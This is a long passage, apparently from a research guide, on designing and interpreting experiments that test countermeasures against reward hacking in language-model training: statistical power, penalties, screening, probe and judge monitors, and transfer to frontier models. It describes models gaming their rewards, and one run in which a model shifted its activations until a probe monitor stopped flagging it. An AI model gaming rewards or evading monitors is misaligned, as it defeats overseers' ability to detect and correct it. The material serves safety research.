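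The experiment was too small for this comparison. If the true breakout chances are 100% and 60%, an experiment with ten runs per set has only a 37% chance of producing a significant result. Reaching the conventional target of 80% takes 16 runs per set. The result should count as moderate evidence that easier problems reduce hacking, and the same pattern in the runs with monitors adds some support.

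The timing of the breakout gave a much clearer result. Hacking started 70 steps later on average with the easy problems (p < 0.001). Timing provides more information about each run that breaks out, because a yes-or-no outcome treats a breakout at step 60 the same as one at step 350. If the onset varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 35 steps (an invented figure), a delay of 70 steps would be twice that spread, and about four or five runs per set would usually detect it. The published comparison may also include the runs with monitors, which would lower the p-value further.

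Four of the ten easy runs finished all 400 steps without breaking out, so their onset is later than any in the data, if they have one at all. Averaging only the six runs that hacked understates the delay and biases the comparison. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients still alive when a trial ends, handles this by treating each clean run as "no breakout by step 400".

The rule for counting breakouts may also exaggerate the delay slightly. A run counts as hacking when hacks outnumber correct answers. If the model solves a share s of the problems it attempts honestly, that happens when the odds of a hack exceed s. On the standard set, the model solved about 35% of its honest attempts around the time of a breakout, so hacks had to reach 26% of answers. If it solved 65% on the easy set (an invented figure), they would have to reach 39%. That would take about eight extra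 steps if the odds grew by 8% per step, as in the earlier illustration. Even a model that solved every problem would need only 14 extra steps, so the rule can't account for most of the 70-step delay unless hacking also grew much more slowly on the easy set.

The delay is statistically significant, but the difference in breakouts is not. A delay is useful only if the model learns more in the meantime, and there is some evidence that it does. Among the runs that hacked, models trained on the easier problems solved about 4 percentage points more of the test problems (p = 0.03).

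### The formula for continuous outcomes

For an outcome measured on a scale, such as a solve rate or the step of the breakout, the number of runs needed in each condition is roughly

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / Δ²

Here Δ is the smallest true difference worth detecting, and σ is the standard deviation between runs that differ only in seed. The value z₁ sets the risk of a false alarm (1.96 for a two-sided test at 5%). The value z₂ sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a difference of size Δ if it exists (0.84 for 80%). With these values the formula reduces to about 15.7 × σ²/Δ².

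Verma measured a σ of about 5 percentage points in his own runs, as part of a book of lessons from training language models on one or a few graphics processors. At that σ, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per condition, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes about 99. Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. With three runs per condition, a true gain of 5 points would produce a significant result only about a quarter of the time.

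The same arithmetic applies when measuring whether a countermeasure lowers the solve rate. In the earlier invented comparison, countermeasure B had a solve rate of 21%, against 24% for the patched run. If solve rates vary by 3 points between seeds, showing that this gap is real takes 16 runs of each. A team with four runs of each would probably find no significant difference, and might report that the countermeasure doesn't lower the solve rate. It should instead give the confidence interval for the loss, which would still include losses of several points.

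The formula should use only the spread between complete runs. Verma warns against using the variation between saved copies of one model or the sampling error of the test set. Suppose the true solve rate has a standard deviation of 4 points between runs, and each model answers 500 test questions and solves half of them. Sampling error from the finite test has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, which brings the total to 4.6. With 5,000 questions the total falls only to 4.1, which cuts the number of runs needed to detect a 5-point difference from 14 to 11. Once the test is reasonably large, more runs are a better use of the budget.

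A test can still be too small. Verma picked a model checkpoint that had scored 66.7% and 41.7% on two sets of about 36 questions each, but it scored 55.6% and 35.0% on 500 questions per set. The sampling error on 36 questions is about ±16 points, so picking the best of several checkpoints mostly selected for luck.

Few teams measure σ before they start comparing methods. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe the problems this caused when they trained models to reason in Greek. They spent several weeks trying to explain why their training data did not improve accuracy, and built five more datasets. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and the models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The gap between the best and worst was larger than any difference between datasets or recipes that they had been interpreting.

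They estimated σ at 4.4 points and calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per condition, and that detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. These numbers are about a third higher than Verma's assumptions would give because the team required 90% power. They didn't have the resources for either number of runs. Their experiment measured accuracy after training by imitation, so the figures don't apply to hack rates, but the planning problem is the same.

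An estimate of σ from three runs is very rough. Three values with a standard deviation of 4.4 points are compatible with a true σ from about 2 to 28 points. For the 6.3-point effect, the formula would then give a requirement of between 3 and about 400 runs. A bell curve is also a doubtful fit, because two of the runs nearly matched and the third was far below them. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that roughly one run in three may fail in this way. If so, the data resemble a breakout, and counting failures would be more informative than averaging.

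For this reason, the formula suits solve rates and onset times better than final hack rates. When each run ends near either 0% or 90%, a difference between average hack rates mostly reflects how many runs ended near 90%, and Fisher's test is better for estimating how many runs are needed.

### Getting more from a small budget

A team that can't afford 16 runs of a large model can often afford them with a smaller model or shorter training. Wong and colleagues could do ten runs per condition because their model was small, and Jose and Stastny could repeat runs of a much larger model because each run was so short. The smaller or shorter setup must still produce reward hacking reliably without the countermeasure. Its results may not carry over to larger models, but a single run of a large model gives no measure of the variation between runs.

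Reducing σ can help more than adding runs, because the number of runs needed is proportional to σ². In one of Verma's comparisons, models stored in a 4-bit format varied about a third as much between seeds as models in the usual 16-bit format, which cut the number of runs needed from 56 to about 6 or 7. But a change that makes results steadier may also change what is being measured. Verma had earlier claimed, from a single seed, that the 4-bit models were just as good, but he withdrew the claim when he checked it against his own requirements for the number of runs.

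Continuous outcomes help when the question allows them. Besides the onset step, a team can record the solve rate with the flaw removed or the total weight that training gave to hacks. It can also record the hack rate at a fixed step during the rise, on a log-odds scale so that a change from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as one from 10% to about 50%. The report should still include the count of breakouts, since none of these measures replaces it.

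Paired seeds can remove some of the variation. The team trains one treated and one untreated model with each seed, so that both see the tasks in the same order, and analyses the difference within each pair. If the outcomes of paired runs have a correlation r, the number of pairs needed is the formula's n multiplied by (1 − r), so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. The correlation may be much lower, because the two models start to write different answers as soon as the countermeasure changes an update, so the team needs a pilot to estimate it.

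Pairing also restricts the exact test, because labels can be swapped only within a pair, which gives 2ⁿ arrangements for n pairs. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore about 0.06 with five pairs and 0.03 with six, compared with 0.008 for five unpaired runs on each side. With fewer than six pairs, a team that relies on exact tests should use different seeds for the two groups and compare the groups as a whole.

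### Predictions recorded in advance

An experiment on reward hacking has many possible outcomes to report, including breakouts, onset, final hack rate, solve rate and several spillover tests. If a useless countermeasure has a 5% chance of looking good on each of five independent outcomes, it has a 23% chance of looking good on at least one. A researcher who picks the outcome after seeing the results can therefore accurately report a p-value of 0.05 for a claim that is much weaker than it looks.

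Verma gives an example from a comparison of methods for stabilising training. One method had the highest validation accuracy at step 40 but came fourth when methods were ranked by their highest training reward within 100 steps, partly because it never finished the 100 steps. Both rankings were accurate, so the winner depended on the measure. He recommends fixing the measure and the training budget before launch, and using a held-out test as the main measure because training rewards can be misleading.

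For a countermeasure, the record should state the following before any treated run starts:

- the number of runs in each condition, and their seeds
- the step at which the team will measure the result
- the rule that defines a breakout, and how collapsed runs count
- the one outcome that decides the main claim
- the size and direction of the expected effect

The team should date the record and store it where others can check it. Predicting the direction justifies a one-sided test, which halves the smallest possible p-value, so a comparison of three runs against three can reach exactly 0.05. However, if the countermeasure makes hacking worse, that result can't count as a significant finding in a one-sided test.

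Each run provides more evidence when it tests a more specific prediction. Lyu and colleagues predicted which of two planted exploits a model would learn first. Each of their six runs could have proved them wrong, but the prediction was right every time. Random guessing would have had a 1 in 64 chance of doing as well.

A recorded target also makes it harder to present a partial success as a full one. Kirouane and Petrocheilos set their targets before starting reinforcement learning on a Greek model that obeyed the instruction to think in English less than half the time. Training raised the rate by 9.1 percentage points, which they describe as a real gain that fell short of the target. They also trained a control with random rewards. It showed no change on the two problems that reinforcement learning did fix, so the act of training alone can't explain those gains.

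Adding runs after looking at the results undermines the test in the same way. A team that gets p = 0.09 from ten runs per condition may add two more per condition and test again, repeating until p drops below 0.05. Each test adds another chance of a false positive. The simplest valid approach is to use the first batch as a pilot to choose the outcome and estimate the spread, then base the claim on a fresh batch whose size the team fixes in advance.

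### Correcting for many comparisons

A team that has to make several comparisons can adjust the significance threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and controls the expected share of false alarms among the results called significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th of m with 0.05 × k/m.

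Wong and colleagues tested whether features of hacked answers, such as an explanation after the code, correlated with the judge's mistakes. They ran 70 tests. By chance, about 3.5 should have had a p-value below 0.05, but 37 did. All 37 remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and 26 after Bonferroni. The correlations were small, mostly between −0.1 and 0.1, so each feature explains little of the judge's behaviour.

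Such a correction doesn't fix an error in the unit of analysis. Those 70 tests treated each rollout as independent, but Wong and colleagues point out that rollouts from the same run are not, so the p-values are only approximate. If the model in one run happened to start printing "All tests passed!" often, while the judge was failing on that run for another reason, the run's thousands of rollouts would make the printing and the judge's failures look strongly linked.

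Correcting for multiple comparisons can quickly make significance impossible when there are few runs. With four runs per group, the lowest possible p-value is 0.029, which is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.025 for two comparisons. Five runs per group can pass with up to six comparisons. A team that wants to test ten countermeasures with three runs each would do better to use those runs to choose the two most promising, then test only those with new seeds.

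### An example with twenty runs

Suppose a team can do twenty training runs and wants to test countermeasures A and B. It could use six untreated runs, four patched runs and five runs of each countermeasure. The main outcome would be whether a run breaks out, with a significance threshold of 0.025 for each comparison. If all six untreated runs break out, A passes if none of its five runs breaks out (p = 0.002) or if one does (p = 0.015), but not if two do (p = 0.06). A countermeasure that lowers the true chance of a breakout from 100% to 20% would pass about 74% of the time. One that lowers it to 60% would pass less than 10% of the time, so failing the test would not show that a countermeasure is useless.

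The same twenty runs are much less informative about how much a countermeasure lowers the solve rate. If solve rates vary by 3 points between seeds, comparing five treated runs with four patched ones will reliably detect only a loss of about 6 points or more. Even if all five of A's runs are clean, the true chance of a breakout could still be as high as 45%. The team could fairly report that A reduces hacking in this environment, but it would need many more runs to say that A prevents it.

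## Comparing countermeasures on several measures

When two countermeasures both reduce hacking, which one looks better may depend on what the team measures. One may keep more runs free of hacking, while the other leaves the model more skilled. A fair comparison therefore includes several measures from the same runs.

### Seven measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it hides when used alone |
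|---|---|---|
| Breakout share | runs in which hacking took over, divided by all runs | how much the other runs hacked, and whether they learned anything |
| Average hack rate | mean of the runs' final hack rates on the trained flaw | whether all runs hacked a little or a few hacked constantly |
| Onset | training step at which hacking takes over | how much the model learned before that step |
| Held-out hack rate | hack rate on exploit types kept out of training | whether the untreated model would have hacked there at all |
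| Spillover | score on misconduct tests unrelated to the hacked tasks | how often the model still hacks |
| Solve rate | share of test problems solved with the flaw removed | whether the model would take a shortcut if it could |
| Cost | extra computing, labelling and staff time | whether the countermeasure worked |

Breakout share suits environments where runs hack either almost always or almost never. Wong and colleagues compared average rates in their medical chat environment because the model already agreed with some wrong guesses before training and only gradually learned to do so more often. In the LeetCode environment, the average is misleading. In the team's December 2025 experiments, a penalty based on a simulated detector with 90% accuracy left an average hack rate of 15% across three runs, but one run had broken out and hacked far more often than that, while the other two hacked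 far less.

Onset can mean the step of the first hack or the step at which hacking takes over, and a countermeasure may move only one of them. When Wong and colleagues gave partial credit for each passed test, hacking took over slightly later, though the difference wasn't significant. The model found its first hack no later than it did without partial credit, but the hack then spread more slowly because partly correct answers also earned points, which made the early hacks stand out less.

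Researchers can also estimate the onset of reward hacking before a full training run. *SimHack* (2026) describes a simulation, based on reference runs, that correctly ranked other training recipes by onset when they differed in model size, number of rollouts, learning rate or problem order. None of these changes was a countermeasure, so the simulation is untested for ranking countermeasures.

The amount of extra computing depends heavily on engineering. In the December experiments, a run used five high-end graphics processors for about 3.5 hours with a probe and four for 3 hours without one, so the probe increased computing by nearly half. In *hacktrace* (2026), a probe on Qwen3-8B added 0.06 to 0.15 seconds to training steps that lasted more than 100 seconds. *hacktrace* also measures the average penalty applied to honest solutions that passed their tests. A high average penalty can explain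 why a treated model learned less.

Countermeasures also differ in the information they need. Khalifa and colleagues point out that removing hacks from the imitation examples requires an exact correctness check, but only once, before training. Their penalty requires detecting hacks during training, which is simple in their number puzzles because every hack involves editing a file. Few real environments have hacks that are so easy to detect.

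### Rankings that change with the measure

Khalifa and colleagues compared countermeasures on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after the model had learned the hack from imitation examples. Penalties, inoculation prompting and two prompts that forbade changing the test all brought hacking below 20%. The two prompts did so faster than the penalties, but the stricter one drove the share of puzzles solved honestly to zero, and the milder one left it near 40%. Inoculation prompting lowered honest solving early in training, and the model only partly recovered. With penalties, honest solving recovered and kept improving. Ranking the methods only by how quickly hacking fell would put the stricter prompt near the top, even though it did the most damage to honest solving.

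Two methods can also have similar hack rates but differ in accuracy. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without a countermeasure hacked 49.8% of the time when tested with the prompt opening used in training. A new training penalty called PPR cut this rate to almost zero under four different prompt openings and kept most of the accuracy gained in training. Strengthening the usual penalty on drifting from the starting model also suppressed hacking, but left accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's.

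The result can also depend on which hacks the team counts. Ward and colleagues trained models in environments where a weak monitor could flag some hacks but never flagged others. When they penalised the flagged hacks, the models converged on a high rate of unflagged ones. The penalty therefore succeeds if the team counts only the hacks the monitor can flag, but fails if it counts all hacks.

Wu and Tang also ran each countermeasure in an environment without the flaw, and differences in coding ability there were no larger than the test's chance variation. This check is useful because a developer would apply a countermeasure to every training task, including the many with no flaw.

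### Penalties, screening and inoculation prompting

The December 2025 experiments compared penalties with screening using five detectors: the exact labels, simulated detectors with 90% and 70% accuracy, a probe and a judge model. Three seeds for each combination gave 15 runs with penalties and 15 with screening. Hacking rose above 20% in four of the screening runs and one of the penalty runs. With the judge, screening failed in two of three runs. With the probe, one screened run ended in hacking, while no penalised run produced more than three successful hacks in about 51,000 attempts.

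After adjusting for detector accuracy, screened models solved about 2.3 percentage points more test problems than penalised ones (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3). When the detector wrongly flags an honest answer, a penalty discourages whatever the model did in that answer, whereas screening only leaves it out of training. But dropping many rollouts leaves fewer to learn from, so any hacks the detector misses have more influence on the update.

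Penalties did better on breakouts and screening did better on solve rate, but neither lead was secure. Fisher's exact test on four breakouts against one, with 15 runs each, gives a p of about 0.33, and the interval for the difference in solve rate comes close to zero.

Inoculation prompting gave the least consistent results. When the team removed the prompt for testing, models from some runs hacked little, while models from others had learned the hack almost completely. The team also didn't measure spillover, which inoculation prompting mainly aims to reduce and did reduce in *Shallow Beliefs*. Hack rates alone are therefore the wrong basis for ranking it.

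### How large the penalty must be

Wong and colleagues (2026) ran each condition ten times, with penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 times the 3-point reward for a correct solution. They also varied the detector's threshold and compared a fixed penalty with one proportional to the detector's score. Configurations in which penalties made up a larger part of the reward early in training had fewer runs that hacked or collapsed (r = −0.65). When penalties were small or the detector caught few hacks, the model kept hacking despite occasional penalties and didn't need to evade the detector.

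Simple arithmetic accounts for much of this. Around the time of a breakout, an unpunished hack earned 3.5 points and an honest attempt 1.55 on average. Let w be the penalty, c the share of hacks the detector catches and f the share of honest attempts it wrongly flags. Hacking pays less than honest work only if

w × (c − f) > 1.95

Even a perfect detector therefore needs a penalty of more than 1.95 points, so 1.5 points can't work. Here is the smallest sufficient penalty for several of the paper's detectors, using the error rates that the team measured or set before training:

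| Detector | Hacks caught | Honest work flagged | Penalty needed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 2.4 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 4.9 |
| Simulated, 50% accurate | 50% | 50% | none is enough |
| Probe, strict threshold | 13% | 0.8% | 16 |
| Probe, standard threshold | 51% | 9.6% | 4.7 |
| Probe, loose threshold | 88% | 39.7% | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 235B judge | 67% | 3.5% | 3.1 |

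The standard penalty of 3 points is too small for the standard probe and slightly too small for the judge, and most runs with either ended in hacking. The loose threshold flags about 40% of honest work but needs a smaller penalty than the strict one, which supports the team's advice to prefer detectors that catch more hacks, even if they raise more false alarms. The team had set the three thresholds to give false alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10% on other data, but the two looser ones gave far higher rates on the programming problems. Reporting only the intended rates would understate the harm to honest work.

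The calculation is only a rough guide, because the algorithm compares answers to the same problem. On a problem the model can't solve, a hack is compared with wrong answers worth 0.5 points, so its advantage before penalties is 3 points instead of 1.95. A 90% detector then needs a penalty of 3.75. This is probably why a penalty of 3 failed in one of the December runs, and the team suggested raising it to 4. But larger penalties can make runs collapse.

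The arithmetic also assumes that the error rates stay fixed during training. This is true of simulated detectors, whose random mistakes give the model no pattern to exploit, but not of real detectors.

One run with the loose probe threshold revealed a problem that none of the seven measures catches. The model never started hacking, but it learned to shift its activations until the probe went from flagging about 60% of its answers to flagging almost none. When the team tested the probe on hacks collected earlier, its catch rate had dropped from 89% to 48%. A team that uses a probe during training should therefore run this test afterwards, even if every other result looks good.

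### Which early conclusions held up

Screening was weak again and looks worse than before, since hacking emerged in four of ten runs even with exact labels. Screening with a judge still did no better than a penalty.

In December a probe worked best with a penalty, but the 2026 paper recommends using probes for screening. The detectors and the outcomes measured both differed. The December probe had learned from hacks in the same environment, while the later standard probe had learned from unrelated examples of deception. Models penalised by the later probe learned to shift their activations. Screened models didn't, although some still found hacks that the probe had missed from the start. There is still good evidence for a penalty with a well-matched probe if the priority is avoiding hacks on the trained tasks, and for screening if the priority is keeping the probe usable, though screening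 didn't reduce hacking in the biography environment.

In December, the team found no significant link between a detector's accuracy and the amount of hacking. With more runs, they found that more accurate detectors led to less hacking, though real detectors performed worse than simulated ones. The evidence for the higher solve rate under screening still comes mainly from the December runs. The inoculation results also come mainly from those runs, because the team didn't test inoculation prompting in the 2026 paper.

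### An invented comparison of three countermeasures

Suppose a team tests countermeasures X, Y and Z with ten runs each and gets these results, all invented. The model solved 12% of the test problems before training.

| Measure | Untreated | Patched | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with breakout | 10 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Average hack rate | 85% | 0% | 8% | 24% | 32% |
| Earliest breakout (step) | 70 | none by 400 | 310 | 210 | 150 |
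| Held-out hack rate | 45% | 0% | 30% | 14% | 31% |
| Spillover score | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Solve rate, flaw removed | 8% | 24% | 18% | 21% | 19% |
| Computing (untreated = 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Y beats Z on every measure, so no developer has a reason to choose Z, whichever measures they care about. Someone who compared Z only with X might have kept Z, because it preserves slightly more skill than X. The difference between three breakouts and four could easily be due to chance, so the reason to reject Z is its much higher hack rate on unseen exploits.

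X is better at preventing the trained hack and uses less compute, while Y is better on unseen exploits, spillover and skill. If the team can recognise a broken run and start again, each clean model takes about 1.2 times the compute of an untreated run with X (1.1 / 0.9) and 2.0 times with Y (1.4 / 0.7). A developer with limited compute whose tasks mostly share one known flaw might reasonably choose X. Y is the better choice for a developer worried about undiscovered flaws, since models trained with X still hack in 30% of rollouts on unfamiliar exploits.

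Suppose the team turns each result into a score between 0 and 1 and averages the seven. For most measures, 0 is the untreated result and 1 is the patched one. For the solve rate, 0 is instead the 12% measured before training. For computing, 1 means the countermeasure uses no extra and 0 means it doubles the amount. X averages 0.69, Y 0.67 and Z 0.48, so X is narrowly ahead. But the first three measures all describe hacking on the trained flaw, so the average counts it three times. If the team first averages those three into one score, X gets 0.63 and Y gets 0.69, so Y is ahead on the same results.

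A single score would also hide the reason to reject Z. Z would score below Y under any weights, whereas the order of X and Y depends on the weights, but readers would see only a gap between two numbers in each case. Based on an audit of ten language models, Ulurmak and Kurban similarly argued for reporting capability, robustness and disclosure separately instead of as one safety score. A team that must pick one countermeasure can instead set limits in advance and choose the cheapest one that meets them. For example, only Y meets a limit of 0.12 on the spillover score.

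### What a report must state

For others to check a comparison, the report needs to include:

- the flaw, how the model came to know of it, and how often the model hacked before training
- the rule for counting a hack, the denominator and the rule for a breakout
- the result of every run on every measure, including collapsed runs, with the number of seeds
- the same measures for the untreated and patched runs, and the model's scores before training
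- the exact countermeasure, including the penalty in points next to the reward for a correct answer, the detector's threshold or the full wording of a prompt
- the detector's catch rate and false alarm rate on the training tasks, at the start and at the end of training
- the held-out exploits and spillover tests, and the prompts used with them
- the extra computing and labelling, and every setting the team tried and dropped

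## From small experiments to frontier training

No developer can afford to train a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its day, ten times for each countermeasure. Most of the evidence therefore comes from small models trained on tasks with known flaws. How much of it carries over to frontier training is a matter of judgment, because that training runs much longer and covers many kinds of task whose flaws nobody has listed.

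### Which way each difference could mislead

Experiments on small models probably overstate how well monitors would work in a frontier run. A larger model can find subtler exploits and disguise them better, and Wong and colleagues warn that probes may be harder to train for larger models. In most of their runs, the judge was Qwen3 235B, which has nearly 60 times as many parameters as the model it monitored. A developer training its most capable model has no judge with that large an advantage.

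Results from a small model on easy tasks may also overstate how much a larger model would hack those tasks, because the larger model solves more of them honestly and so gains less from hacking. Golechha and colleagues got more consistent hacking, especially from the more capable models, after switching to harder programming problems on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only about 5%.

In an experiment with a single environment, a team can tune its monitor to that environment. The judge that caught 67% of hacks in the programming problems caught only 14% of the sycophantic answers in medical chat at a similar false alarm rate. A developer who monitors hundreds of environments can't tune the judge for each one, so the small experiment overstates how well the judge would work. But a frontier run also contains many sound tasks on which honest work keeps earning reward. These may slow the spread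 of hacking and leave less of it for the countermeasure to prevent.

The number and difficulty of the exploits matter in a similar way. When there is only one easy flaw, researchers know what to look for and can label every hack exactly, which makes a countermeasure look more reliable than it would be against unknown flaws. An easy flaw also gives full marks on every problem, so a penalty that fails to stop it might still work against an exploit that rarely succeeds.

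Monitoring is also less worthwhile when hacks are rare. Suppose a detector flags 90% of hacks and 10% of honest rollouts (invented figures). If half of all rollouts are hacks, 90% of its flags are correct. If one in a thousand is a hack, fewer than 1% are correct. Penalizing flagged rollouts would affect the same share of honest ones in both cases, but there is far less hacking to prevent in the second. An experiment in which hacks are common therefore overstates how worthwhile the detector would be when they are rare.

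Short training runs miss failures that appear late. If a treated run had a 2% chance of a breakout in every 100 steps (another invented figure), 8% of runs would break out within 400 steps and 87% within 10,000. Short tasks also miss failures, because a model that writes one answer has fewer chances to misbehave than an agent that works for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures of a long-running model that the company's existing tests had missed and that led the company to pause internal access.

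Developers also train frontier models to be honest and to refuse harmful requests, whereas a small experiment may start from a model with little or no such training. The experiment may then overestimate a countermeasure, if safety training already discourages hacking, or underestimate it, if the countermeasure only works on a model that has learned what honest work is. For example, the Olmo models that learned to hack from the synthetic documents of Golechha and colleagues started without post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI had already post-trained the GPT-OSS models that did not learn to hack. The two families differ in many other ways, so post-training is only one possible explanation.

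Finally, a newer model may have read a lot about reward hacking in its pretraining text. It may know common exploits, so an experiment on an older model could understate how quickly a frontier model would find them. It may also recognise common tests and behave better in them, which would make a countermeasure look effective at the frontier when it isn't. But knowing about exploits doesn't seem to be enough to cause hacking. Golechha and colleagues found that their documents taught models about the exploits but mostly didn't make them hack more before reinforcement learning, unless the prompt mildly encouraged it.

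### Carrying design rules to medical chat and biographies

Wong and colleagues tested one of these differences by applying the rules they had developed on programming problems to their other two environments. The rules were to lower the monitor's threshold so that it catches more hacks, to replace the hardest training tasks with easier ones, and to use a stronger judge or, if the monitor is a probe, screening instead of a penalty. They kept the model and most of the training settings the same. The biography runs lasted only 200 steps because hacking appeared much earlier in them.

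| Environment | Monitor | Change in hack rate without the rules | Change with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | judge | some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Medical chat | probe | no reduction | −22.4 points |
| Biographies | judge | no reduction | −86.2 points |
| Biographies | probe | no reduction | −9 points |

All changes are relative to untreated runs. In medical chat, both improved monitors matched the patched runs, and each rule contributed. The judge did not reduce medical accuracy, while the probe reduced it by 1.2 points. In biographies, the judge's success depended mainly on the lower threshold and the stronger judge model.

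The probe's error rates suggest why the same rules helped it much less in biographies. In medical chat, lowering the threshold raised the share of hacks it caught from 18% to 75%, but also raised false alarms from 10% to 48%. In biographies, the share caught rose only from 62% to 68%, and false alarms from 27% to 32%. Even with the lower threshold, the probe missed most hacks once the model began inventing facts frequently.

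Even the nine-point fall may overstate the probe's effect. A biography counted as a hack if fewer than 20% of its claims were correct and its detail score was above 0.70. With the improved probe, the average share of correct claims was 0.11, the same as in the untreated runs, while the detail score fell from 0.96 to 0.88. The model probably invented slightly fewer facts, but it didn't become more accurate.

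These tests changed the subject and the kind of hack, but they used the same small model, a similar length of training and a single known flaw per environment. The team also set the monitors' thresholds using examples from the new environments, so the experiment supports a procedure that includes recalibration. It doesn't show that a monitor tuned on code will work elsewhere without recalibration, which a developer would need for environments with unknown flaws.

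### Two laboratory studies

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested a method from academic research in a pipeline close to production. Midtraining is extra training on documents after pretraining and before the later stages. Tice and colleagues had earlier found that training on documents about well-behaved AI systems made models choose better actions, while documents about misbehaving ones made them choose worse.

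OpenAI took a pretrained model about the size of its o4-mini and made three versions. It trained one on 230,000 documents in which an AI chooses the aligned action, another on the same number in which the AI chooses the misaligned action, and the third on neither set. All three then went through the same post-training, which included reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training because it could strengthen or mask the documents' effect. The three models scored about the same on tests of general ability.

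The researchers then tested the models in settings increasingly unlike the documents. On multiple-choice questions from the earlier study, the models ranked as expected, but with smaller gaps than in that study. In chat tests, the two sets of documents had mostly similar effects, and both models scored at least as well as the one without documents. When the models acted as agents, the three models' average scores didn't differ significantly.

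Some of these agentic tests measured reward hacking, using coding tasks that required impossible speed, an impossibly short solution, or a prediction score that the models could reach only by training on the test data. But the conclusion that there was no difference is based on an average that also includes tests for scheming, which could hide an effect on hacking alone. OpenAI also trained only one model per condition, too few to detect a modest effect.

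The negative result may apply only to this kind of document. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents discussing the rules it should follow, then on aligned behaviour, and report substantially less misbehaviour by agents. OpenAI's pipeline did not include this training on aligned behaviour, which could explain part of the difference. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report that rewarding beneficial behaviour in realistic scenarios brought improvements beyond the training domains. Neither finding establishes that a countermeasure against reward hacking would generalize as widely.

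The other study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026), tested whether AI agents could develop countermeasures themselves. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including reward hacking. They repeatedly proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, and received a score on several benchmarks.

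The team checked the results on a benchmark that the agents never saw, in automated audits with Petri, and on a larger model. On reward hacking, the best method closed 96% of the gap between the untreated model's score and a perfect one on the benchmarks the agents were optimising. It also beat the untreated model on the hidden benchmark, a set of text adventures in which reward conflicts with ethics. The methods beat the untreated models in almost all the audits across the ten kinds of misbehaviour.

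The paper's test on larger models was weak for reward hacking. It reports success on models up to 4.7 times larger, but that figure is for power seeking. For reward hacking, the team went only from 2 billion to 4 billion parameters. The team also ran searches on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters and on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 65% on the audit, close to the released model's 72%. But the ten behaviours listed for these audits, from misinformation to emotional reliance, don't include reward hacking.

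The method that reduced reward hacking also lowered the model's score on grade-school mathematics by 10 points. It passed the study's check on general ability because that check reliably detects only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, where a model would encounter new flaws in its scoring. Their agents mostly used fine-tuning on examples, so a developer can learn little from the study about a penalty that acts while a hack is spreading.

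One of their side experiments is relevant to anyone testing a countermeasure in a single environment. A team of agents optimised against only one benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in its input. Their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2% on a second and −12% on a third, where it made the model worse.

### A sequence of tests from cheap to costly

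The useful test that takes the least compute is to repeat the experiment with other model families at the same size. Hacking differs between families even after identical training, as it did for Qwen and GPT-OSS on unseen exploits, so each family needs its own untreated and patched runs. Three families, three conditions and five runs each make 45 runs, which take 360 to 540 processor-hours at the 8 to 12 per run that Wong and colleagues report. A team can then drop countermeasures that help only one family before using more compute.

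Next, the team can test models of several sizes from one family. Larger models will find the same problems easier, so a fall in hacking could come from the problems and not the countermeasure. The team should choose problems separately for each model so that all the models start with a similar solve rate. It should also include runs in which the monitor is no more capable than the model it watches, since that is the developer's situation.

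Suppose a countermeasure removes 90% of avoidable hacking at 4 billion parameters, 75% at 30 billion and 60% at 120 billion (invented results). The reduction shrinks by about 20 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. If that trend continued, the countermeasure would remove about 40% at 1,200 billion parameters. Three points can't establish that it continues, but they are a good reason not to quote the 90% figure for much larger models.

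The third test uses varied environments. Most tasks should be sound, a minority should have flaws of various kinds, and colleagues who did not design the countermeasure should choose some of those flaws. Some tasks should take many steps. The team uses one monitor with one setting throughout and trains for much longer than in the original experiment. The test is expensive mainly because people have to build the tasks and label hacks that no program can check.

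The last test is a branch of a real training run. The developer copies the model's parameters partway through training and continues training twice, once with the countermeasure and once without, on the same tasks in the same order. A branch has the same model size, pretraining text and environments as the real run, which no small experiment can reproduce. The work on the early Opus checkpoint is a partial example because it started from an unfinished production model, but it aimed to improve the model's audit scores after training, not to prevent hacking during training.

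The untreated branch may learn to hack better than any model the developer has released, so it needs strict isolation and nobody should deploy it. If the model had already learned to hack when it was copied, the comparison tests whether the countermeasure removes the habit rather than prevents it. The developer will probably have money for only one or two pairs of branches, too few to measure the variation between runs. The cheaper tests help because the team can use them to record a prediction, such as a fall of at least half, that a single pair could contradict.

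### What counts as successful transfer

A countermeasure can transfer to a new setting in three senses. It may still reduce hacking, it may rank the same against other countermeasures, or it may reduce hacking by a similar amount. A developer deciding whether to add a safeguard with few drawbacks only needs to know that it will still reduce hacking. Choosing between two safeguards requires their ranking to transfer, and predicting how much hacking will remain requires the size of the reduction to transfer.

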